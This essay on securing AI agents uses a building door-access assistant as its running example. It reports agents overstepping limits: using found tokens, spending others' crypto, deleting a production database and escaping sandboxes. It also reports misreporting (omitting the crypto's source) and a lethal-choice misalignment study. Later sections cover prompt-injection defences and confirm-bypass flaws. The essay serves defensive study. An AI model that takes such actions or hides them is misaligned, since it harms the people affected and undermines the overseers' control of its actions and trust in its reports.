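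Even a very low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy independently had a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. In practice, copies of one email will often succeed or fail together, so the attacker could get into no buildings or a great many.

For the server room, the argument for limiting the assistant's credential is much stronger than the argument for relying on a more resistant model. If the credential can't open that door or change the access rules, an email asking for either will fail, however persuasive it is. An administrator can test the limit before Jonas sends any email, and it also holds if the assistant oversteps with no outsider involved. Within the access the assistant does have, it must still decide who gets Jonas's code, and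 there Maya depends on the model's judgement or her own. Anyone who connects a building's assistant through an administrator account should therefore narrow that account's permissions before paying for a more resistant model.

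## When the agent exceeds its clearance on its own

An assistant can go beyond what Maya allowed even when no outsider has sent it a misleading email. In the best-documented cases, something blocks the task and the agent finds a way around it. Suppose the assistant can't create Jonas's pass in the door software because its token has expired. It could stop and tell Maya that she needs to log in again, or it could look for another login that works.

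*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI-testing research group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and tried to avoid detection. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

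The catalogue can't show how common this is. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, so a company that publishes more about its models will look worse. Incidents that nobody noticed or reported are missing.

The three cases below went wrong in different ways. None involved a door, but all involved the kinds of credentials and permissions that a door connector uses.

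### A token that belonged to someone else

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use it for ordinary work. One employee asked it to make a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that somebody had left there, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the model was aware the token belonged to a different user. Anthropic doesn't record what the model told the employee.

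Narrowing a grant doesn't prevent this, because the limits apply only to the credential that the assistant was supposed to use. Write *L* for the assistant's effective authority under the four limits described earlier, and *C*(*k*) for everything that a found credential *k* allows. The assistant can now do anything in

*L* ∪ *C*(*k*).

If Maya once saved her administrator password in a setup guide that the assistant can read, *C*(*k*) includes all four doors. The organisation's rule barring assistants from the server room won't help unless the door software can tell that an assistant is using the password.

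A second case from the same trial is harder to judge. The model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to ask a help bot in a public channel from its user's account. The user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but it is unclear whether they covered posting in public under the user's name, a detail people tend to forget to specify.

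Anthropic also had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during internal coding work. The check turned up occasional further cases of the model grabbing tokens, and some of it switching to overly broad permissions after narrower ones failed. So a two-hour pass for one door is a weak safeguard if the assistant can fall back on an administrator account when the narrow request fails.

### A permission the agent decided it didn't need

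In June 2026, an internal research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the job included putting programs on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Sepolia's currency has no monetary value, but the model needed some to run the programs, and the services that normally give it away didn't provide any.

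The model then searched for wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known, so anyone could spend from them. It got back 362 addresses and found an account with enough currency. It considered whether using the money was ethical, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless anyway, and spent them. It left the source of the money out of its final report.

The model may well have been right that nobody would miss the money, but it had assessed harm when it needed to determine whether the owner had agreed. OpenAI drew the same distinction in its report, which described a model substituting its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

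An assistant in Maya's building could make this mistake without doing anything that looks reckless. Suppose the building has used up its visitor passes for the week, and the assistant finds one that belongs to an electrician who finished work last month. No one is using the pass and it opens only the third floor, so the assistant gives it to Jonas. He gets in at 10:00 as planned. The log shows the electrician on the third floor, and if a laptop goes missing that morning, the security staff will call the electrician, who wasn't there.

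OpenAI didn't discover the wallet transaction until September 25, three months after it happened. Anyone who read only the agent's final report would have seen a finished task and had no reason to ask about the money. For a building, this seems to me the most worrying part of the case, because a small overreach goes uncorrected when the report is false or incomplete.

### A token that reached further than anyone knew

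On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, published a full account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had no credential for that, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses. Neither he nor the agent knew that it also allowed every other Railway operation, including deletion.

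A single request deleted the live database in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Railway later helped recover the data and added safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane calls this answer a confession. It's good evidence that the agent had been given the rules, but weaker evidence of why it broke them, since the agent wrote it afterwards in response to a question that invited an apology.

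The agent used a found credential here as well, but the damage came from how much the token could do. If Railway had let Crane limit the token to web addresses, the same request would have returned an error message. Crane blames Railway at least as much as Cursor, and he has a point. He also argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limits.

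Door software can have the same fault. Suppose an administrator creates a token so that the assistant can correct the names on a visitor map, but the token also allows it to delete access groups. While fixing an error, the assistant deletes a group called "test". That group controls access to the lobby, so on Monday morning nobody's badge works there.

### How often agents overreach

Anthropic has tested whether agents exceed their clearance by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox with something useful outside it. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. For the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 of these scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used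 credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described what is probably the same test, or a closely related one, with just over 1,700 scenarios. Siren measures whether the model looked or tried to look outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use.

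| Model | Used outside credentials or files (release test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last three rows covers all the recent models together, including Haiku 5.5. Those models still looked outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios, but they mostly went no further.

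Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes 26 sandboxes that researchers built as traps. Each had a configuration mistake or known weakness that was easy to find, because the researchers were testing whether a model would choose to leave rather than whether it had the skill. They gave the model a dull maintenance job, with messages that urged it to search thoroughly or stressed that the work was urgent, but they threw out any wording that gave it permission to leave. In a typical failure, the model read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that the task allowed this.

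Because every model faced the same temptations, the test is good for comparing them. Mythos 5 used outside material more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, which is far too large a gap to put down to chance. But the percentages don't estimate how often an assistant will overreach at work, as Anthropic itself points out. For that, an administrator would need to know three probabilities:

- *p*₁, the chance that something blocks the errand;
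- *p*₂, the chance that a blocked assistant has a credential within reach that it shouldn't use;
- *p*₃, the chance that it uses the credential.

The chance of misuse on any one errand is the chance that the assistant meets an obstacle (*p*₁), times the chance that a stray credential is then within reach (*p*₂), times the chance that the assistant then misuses it (*p*₃). Siren sets *p*₁ and *p*₂ high by design, so it mainly measures *p*₃. Suppose, with invented figures, that *p*₁ is one in 50 and *p*₂ is one in ten. Mythos 5.2, with a *p*₃ of 3.1%, would then misuse a credential about once in 16,000 errands, and Mythos 5, at 39%, about once in 1,300. Clearing old passwords out of shared files lowers *p*₂ for every model, including any the supplier switches to later.

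Even *p*₃ may not hold outside the test. The recent models said they suspected they were being tested in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. They may have behaved well because they guessed that someone was watching, or the same training may have made them both more careful and more suspicious. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic can't tell which. There is also an error in the other direction, because the researchers ran the models without the safeguards in the finished products.

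Rates in monitored use are much lower. Anthropic reported in its September system card that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). This doesn't contradict the high rates in Siren, because most responses involve no obstacle and no stray password.

#### Break-ins during security exercises

Rare failures can still be serious. In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

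In the worst of these, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library where most Python programmers get software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was still about 30%.

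Those models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. A building assistant also isn't trying to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The final search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other incident as severe. But Anthropic's pre-release testing hadn't predicted these four incidents, so a good test result is only limited reassurance.

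### Why they do it

#### Persistence and training

The simplest explanation for all three cases above is that the agent keeps going when it should stop, though this mostly describes the behaviour without explaining where the habit comes from. Anthropic found similar persistence in the security incidents, where the models kept trying to solve the exercise even when that could cause harm, and calls it recklessness.

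Training could produce it. Many models learn partly by trial and error, with a reward for success. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. When the permitted route is blocked, stopping to ask the user earns nothing. A workaround that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so training favours the workaround however small *p* is. To change that, the developer has to reward stopping or penalise the overreach. If stopping earns *r* points, and a workaround costs *c* points whenever the developer catches it, which happens with probability *d*, the workaround still pays when

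*p* − *dc* > *r*.

A developer who seldom notices overreach, so that *d* is small, will go on encouraging it.

The evidence for this account is mixed. Anthropic has been repairing or removing training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, and has added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that O'Rahilly told Wired the added training could be a main reason for the improvement on Siren. Yet Anthropic doesn't think that training fully explains Mythos 5.2's low rate. Clubic reports that this model's use of outside resources fell during trial-and-error training, the opposite of what the simple account predicts.

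Anthropic also looked for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same results without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers found examples of such reasoning in training transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and they couldn't identify a single cause. Training evidently matters, but nobody has shown that rewards for finishing tasks cause most of the problem.

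#### Unclear instructions

Users often don't tell an agent where its limits are, and stating them helps a good deal. In the Siren study, models reached outside the sandbox 68–96% less often when their instructions included a description of it and six rules. The rules included not using credentials unrelated to the task, and stopping to tell someone when the task needed access the model didn't have. One of the models in the security incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, had assumed that a real company was a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

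Clear instructions aren't enough, though. Even with the six rules, Mythos 5 reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios. The PocketOS agent broke a rule against destructive commands. The model that borrowed a colleague's GitHub token had identified the token's owner, so the lack of a rule probably doesn't explain the misuse.

Tests of Opus 4.6 show how much an agent's rule-breaking can depend on the setting. Anthropic gave it coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, and it cheated on 50% of them. When the instructions asked it to report an unreasonable task and not to cheat, the rate fell to 23%. But when the model worked through a computer's screen, it often found unapproved ways around impossible tasks even though its instructions discouraged this. For example, when it was asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it. An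 assistant that fills in forms on the door software's administration page is also working through a screen.

#### Goals of the model's own

More alarmingly, a model might exceed its clearance to serve its own interests. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers, put models in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. The model could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services, although its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the models tested cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

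The researchers built the scenario to force a conflict and acknowledged that it was extremely contrived. The executive's plans threatened both the model and the goal it had been given, and a message in its inbox gave it a way to get rid of him. The experiment shows that a model can choose a lethal action under those conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. The simpler lesson for a building's owner is that no email assistant should be able to cancel a life-safety alarm.

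Evidence from real use suggests that the models are not pursuing private goals. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found no sign of unexpected, coherent goals. In the security incidents, the models stuck to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight.

This evidence is limited because much of it comes from what models write about their own reasoning. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided that what the models said they believed didn't justify such strong claims. Measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than the internal states behind them. Hidden motives therefore remain possible, but excessive persistence explains the known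 cases without them.

An administrator can make overreach less likely without settling the question. If agents mostly overstep when they get stuck, giving them another option at that point helps. Siren reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points when models had a tool for reporting a weakness in it to the people who ran it. Maya's assistant could have a similar tool for telling her that it can't create Jonas's pass, and she would need to treat that message as a good result.

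## Checking every action outside the model

Maya could tell her assistant never to unlock the server room, and it would usually obey. But an instruction in a prompt can't enforce the rule, because the model may misread it or reason its way around it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so despite having a rule against destructive commands.

A policy check is ordinary software, outside the model, that allows or refuses each action. If the check refuses every attempt to unlock the server room, it doesn't matter why the model proposed unlocking it, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the lock.

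Where the check runs also matters. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. One recurring weakness is a safeguard that runs inside the agent's own process, where whatever subverts the agent can also subvert the safeguard. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, didn't want to rely on controls in its employees' AI applications, partly because employees could turn them off. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, describes the layer Cloudflare put in front of its connectors instead. If an agent tries to merge a code change, WriteGuard blocks the call before the program that would merge it can start.

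Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to every tool call, including those that only read data. Tool calls are convenient to check because each one specifies an operation and a target, which software can compare with a rule.

### One unlock, from request to relay

On Thursday Jonas arrives with a dead phone, so he can't show the QR code for his pass. He signs in at reception. Maya's grant also lets the assistant unlock the third-floor door for him once between 10:00 and 12:00. At 10:20 the model proposes a call to unlock "third floor" for Jonas.

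The check first has to work out which door "third floor" means. It looks this up in the building's records and finds door 17. If the floor had two controlled doors, the check should refuse the call and prompt for a specific door, because a guess could open the wrong one. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that similarly identifies the object before making a decision, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation will reach that object.

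The rule could look like this:

```text
check_unlock(call, session):
    grant = latest version of the session's grant
    door  = look up call.door in the building's records

    refuse unless the lookup found exactly one door
    refuse unless the user's account, the assistant's ceiling
                  and the building's rules all allow this unlock
    refuse unless the grant is active and names this door
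    refuse unless grant.start <= current time < grant.end
    refuse unless call.visitor = grant.visitor
    refuse unless reception has signed in that visitor
    refuse unless grant.unlocks_left > 0

    subtract 1 from grant.unlocks_left
    return a permit for this door and this version of the grant,
           valid once, for 10 seconds
```

The check must confirm that an unlock remains and reduce the count in a single step. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both pass when only one unlock is left.

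Here is what happens to three calls:

| Time on Thursday | Proposed call | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Unlock "third floor" for Jonas | Every condition holds | Permit for door 17 |
| 10:40 | Unlock "server room" for Jonas | The assistant's ceiling excludes that door | Refused |
| 12:10 | Unlock "third floor" for Jonas | The grant ended at 12:00 | Refused |

Jonas's email might have prompted the second call, perhaps with a convincing explanation. The explanation makes no difference, because the rule doesn't take explanations as input.

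For the first call, the check signs the permit with a key that the model doesn't have and sends it to the door server. The server then confirms that the signature is genuine, that the permit is for door 17, that nobody has used it, that it hasn't expired, and that Maya hasn't changed the grant in the meantime. It tells the controller to operate the relay only if all five conditions hold.

Reception's record is better evidence that Jonas has arrived than the model's word, though neither check can tell who is standing at the door.

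### Progent: rules for tools and their arguments

A developer could write that unlock rule by hand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a general system for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool call when the call's arguments meet certain conditions, such as "allow unlock when the door is 17". Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it normally gives the agent the reason so the agent can try something else.

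A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, if Maya asks the assistant to arrange a pass for "Thursday's contractor", the agent can learn from her calendar that this is Jonas, and the model can then propose adding his name to the rules.

To decide whether a change needs approval, Progent uses a solver that can reason about every possible call. Write *A*(*P*) for all the calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

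*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Replacing "any contractor" with "Jonas" passes the solver's check because the new rule allows less. Adding the server room fails because it allows more, so Progent refers the change to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting. A planted instruction may fool the model that writes the rules, but the solver will still detect the added access.

An organisation can add permanent rules that Progent applies before the task's rules. A permanent rule that forbids agents from unlocking the server room would hold whatever the model wrote. A permanent rule that allows an action needs more care, because Progent then skips the task's rules for that call. If the building permanently allowed agents to unlock the third floor, the limits in Maya's grant would no longer apply there.

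Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while planted text tries to redirect them. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but only 1.0% did once it was in place. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

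These results understate the protection Progent can give, because it was set to approve every proposed expansion, as a careless user might. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. However, the researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions. The main tests also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was easier to mislead than later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

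Progent needs extra model calls to write and revise the rules, and Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money these add. Applying a rule should take little time. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) timed their system's policy check at about 15 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct rules and because hostile text could lead an update to loosen those rules. The solver largely addresses the second criticism, if the approver sometimes refuses. It doesn't address the first, because comparing the new rules with the old ones doesn't show whether the old ones were right.

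### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

An agent protected by Progent can read Jonas's email and then decide what to do next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), sets the agent's steps before anything reads the email.

It splits the work between two language models, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, explain. A planner sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes a complete program for the task. A second model reads the outside material and answers the program's questions about it, but can't change the program. For Jonas's visit, the planner might write:

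```text
email = find_email(sender = "Jonas")
name  = reader_model("What is the visitor's full name?", email)
create_pass(visitor = name, door = "third floor",
            start = "Thursday 10:00", end = "Thursday 12:00")
```

A request in the email for access to the server room has no effect, because no step in the program would act on it. But the program still takes the name from the email, so a forged email could put a stranger's name on the pass.

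CaMeL tracks where each value came from. The software that runs the program records that the door and hours came from Maya and the name came from an email. Before it creates the pass, it can apply a rule, such as requiring the door to come from Maya and the name to match the contractor's booking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as an advantage over restrictions that only permit or block a whole service. Under those restrictions, if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it leak data in a plausible message.

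Ma and Schmid ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for an undefended agent in their main comparison. They had to adapt the code to their test, which may account for some of the loss, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete.

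One drawback is the extra preparation. The planner has to write the code for handling a tool's reply before the tool runs, so it needs the reply's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions left out this format. The researchers added it and consider this a modest, one-time job.

Tasks whose steps depend on outside material are a more serious problem. If Maya says "do whatever Jonas's email asks", the planner can't write the program, because only the email contains the steps. Such requests are risky but common.

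CaMeL is also harder to use when an agent works through a computer's screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it won't see. Foerster and colleagues built a version that writes many alternative branches. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of the steps never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, it kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A fake button or pop-up could still mislead the model that reads the screen and send the program down the wrong branch, which the researchers call branch steering. These findings are further reasons to give Maya's assistant a connector instead of the administration page.

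A fixed plan may not be necessary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) keeps the usual loop, in which the agent acts, sees the result and decides again, but restricts where information can flow. Its agent completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one. The benchmark counted that attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's choice of hotel, even though it booked the right one.

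### A custodian for the credential

Checking tool calls does little good if the agent can find Maya's password and log in some other way. A credential custodian is a separate program that keeps the password and performs approved operations itself, so the model never has the password.

Many connectors could use a check outside the model. According to figures cited in *Agent Authenticator*, 88% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers need credentials, and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Another survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 were valid.

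Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed a custodian that ties each approval to an exact operation. In Maya's building it would work like this:

1. The assistant proposes an operation *o*: create a third-floor pass for Jonas, valid on Thursday from 10:00 to 12:00. In place of the password, it gives the name under which the custodian stores it.
2. The custodian sends the operation to Maya's phone, with a random number *r* that it will accept only once.
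3. The phone shows her the operation. If she accepts, a passkey on the phone signs β = H(*r*, H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint.
4. The custodian recomputes β for the operation it is about to perform and checks the signature. If they match, it uses the password to create the pass and tells the assistant only the result.

If someone changes the door after Maya accepts, β changes and the signature no longer matches. Her approval also supplies a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the password, so a thief who copies the custodian's stored files can't read the password. The design also supports a standing grant for repeated operations, so she doesn't have to approve every call.

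Yu and colleagues support the design with mathematical proofs and timings but did not test it against attacks, so there is no success rate to compare with Progent's. In timings with a simulated passkey, the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds to a call that otherwise took 0.45, not counting the time a person takes to decide. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it is using the password. Protecting against that requires special hardware.

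In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a custodian made by their own company. They ran 16 probes from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. None found the credential there or got the custodian to send it to the wrong website, and a legitimate request to GitHub worked. This is a useful check that the product does what it should, but 16 probes by its maker are weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. One of the two connectors they tried failed because the custodian put the key in the wrong part of the request.

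Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't reduce what the credential can do. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. By their scores, their custodian cut the risk of an agent finding a credential from 20 to 4, but it cut the risk from a connector with too many rights only from 20 to 15. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a custodian for healthcare agents, notes that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the custodian's interface, but not to the credentials. If that interface forwards any request to the door server with an administrator's password attached, the attacker can do nearly everything a borrowed login would allow.

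The custodian therefore needs rules of its own. In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the custodian restricts each request to an approved destination and form. Before using the secret, it also checks that the request belongs to the current session, isn't a repeat, hasn't expired and is within its quota. For Maya's building, the custodian could offer only one action, "create a pass for this visitor".

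### Where checks fail

A check can go wrong if it relies on a misleading description of what a tool does. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to spot these tools without knowing which ones to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded. A door connector could cause the same problem without an attacker. For example, an update might add a tool called "test lock", described as a diagnostic, that releases the lock for five seconds. A rule that allows all diagnostics would then let the assistant open the server room. An administrator should allow tools by name and test them on a real door after each update.

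The assistant may also have a second route to the same door. Forbidding it to unlock the server room achieves little if it can assign a new PIN or change the door's schedule. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Those lists were for computer commands, but anyone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of every route.

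A list of permitted operations is safer because it blocks routes that nobody thought of, but only if those routes pass through the check. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its connectors, where it can't check the use of tools built into the agent. It also wouldn't check actions taken through a browser logged in to the administration page. The building should therefore give the assistant's door credential only to the custodian, and keep the assistant out of any browser where Maya is logged in.

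Something can also change between the check and the action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a compromised agent might get approval for door 17 and then substitute another door. SecureClaw prevents this by tying each approval to the exact request with an HMAC, the keyed code that macaroons also use. A separate program recomputes the code before acting. In a test, it rejected all 25 attempts to alter, reuse or mix up approvals and accepted all four legitimate requests.

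Circumstances may also change while the request stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. If an agent queues a trade under version 41 and its trading limit then shrinks, the authority moves to version 42 and the system rejects the queued trade. The permit in the unlock rule carries a version number for the same reason. If Maya cancels the visit just after the check has approved an unlock, the door server will refuse the unlock. The version number won't help with a pass already stored in an offline controller.

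Finally, the rule may permit the harmful act. SecureClaw reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from 198 to 4 out of 629, and its policy allowed all four. Three involved a person or account that the attacker had chosen or that the rule didn't specify, and one applied a permitted operation to the wrong object. A rule that allows third-floor passes for "a contractor" doesn't specify the person, so an attacker can choose who gets the pass.

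Naming Jonas in the rule fixes that, unless Maya picks the wrong Jonas from the contact list. Every check would then work correctly and still let in a stranger. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that the enforcement systems all assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in writing the policy. The software that enforces the grant can't catch Maya's mistake, but a colleague who reads the grant before Thursday could.

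### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Checking every action against rules can make an assistant less useful, because nobody can write rules for every errand and the assistant may refuse anything unfamiliar. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw's agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, nine fewer than the undefended agent.

The rules don't have to foresee every task if the system can safely handle the ones they miss. Progent blocks an unfamiliar call and lets the agent propose a wider policy. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Even with updates turned off, rules written from the user's request alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Real work may be less predictable than a benchmark, so an assistant in an office could need approval more often.

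A refusal can also suggest a safe alternative. SecureClaw's refusals do this, for example by suggesting that the agent save a draft and ask the user to approve it. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, these suggestions raised task completion from 70% to 86%, and still no attack succeeded. The unlock rule could likewise return the message "The server room is outside this grant. Ask Maya."

Unforeseen situations usually involve a new reason for opening a door rather than a new operation. If a pipe bursts in the server room and a plumber is waiting at reception, the operation is still "unlock the server room once". The check should refuse the operation, and someone with authority over the room should decide whether to let the plumber in.

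## When a person must approve, and what approval is worth

Someone who decides to let the plumber into the server room is giving an approval, which Zhou and Zhang define as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges a grant. An approval is worth something only if a person gave it and knew what it covered. Some connectors don't even ensure that a person gave it.

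### Who sends the confirmation

Many connectors split a change into two steps. When the assistant proposes a change, the connector returns a preview, and it makes the change only after someone confirms. For Jonas's visit, the preview should name the door, the visitor, the hours and the number of uses. The connector should store that exact proposal, record who confirmed it and when, and then run the stored version. If it accepts new details along with the confirmation, the assistant can preview a third-floor pass and then create a server-room pass.

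The UniFi Access connector uses this preview-and-confirm flow for visitor passes, credential changes and door controls, according to PyPI, so unlocking a door needs a confirmation. Its documentation doesn't specify who must confirm. The same developer's connector for network equipment requires the extra argument `confirm=true` for every tool that changes something, according to PyPI's *UniFi Network MCP Server*. The model writes the arguments of a tool call, so it can supply this one itself. An administrator can also skip the preview with a setting meant for automated workflows. The door connector may well work the same way, and a buyer should assume so until a test shows otherwise.

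Another developer's UniFi connector does let the model confirm an unlock. Glama's *unlock_door*, a page in a directory of connectors, shows code that checks the call for a `confirm` value. If the value is missing, the connector cancels the unlock and replies that setting `confirm=true` will open the door, so the model can add the value and try again. A third UniFi connector listed on Glama accepts the argument but ignores it. Its developer warns that it "is not an approval control" and advises users to set their assistant app to ask before each change.

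PerformanceHub relies on an instruction in the tool's description that the assistant must check with the user before unlocking a door, unless the user clearly asked for that specific door. The exception is sensible because Maya gains little from confirming what she has just typed, but the model decides whether her request was clear.

According to Help Net Security, Genea's connector lists what a "high-impact" action will affect and waits for approval. The two examples are deleting a user and revoking access. Both take access away, but the greater danger at a door is usually letting the wrong person in. The announcement mentions that the assistant can unlock the loading dock, but doesn't list this as an action that needs approval. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the model could give the approval itself.

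Software between the assistant and the connector can request approval directly from the person. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes a gateway that does this through elicitation, an MCP feature that sends a request to the app the person is using, where they can approve or refuse it. This works only if a person is running the app, because a program running it unattended might respond automatically.

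### Binding a yes to one operation

The custodian that Yu and colleagues designed, described earlier, acts only on an operation that Maya has signed on her phone. Their protocol, SUDP, also specifies what that operation must contain. For Jonas's pass, it might look like this:

```text
act:    type     = use a stored credential
        target   = the door-software password
        scope    = create one pass: door 17, Jonas,
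                   Thursday 10:00–12:00
bind:   redeemer = the custodian
valid:  expiry   = Tuesday 09:10
        uses     = 1
```

As with the task token, the expiry limits when the pass can be created, not when it can be used at the door. With a one-use limit, a second request to create the same pass fails. The single-use random number in the signature expires within minutes, and the custodian uses it up even if a later check fails.

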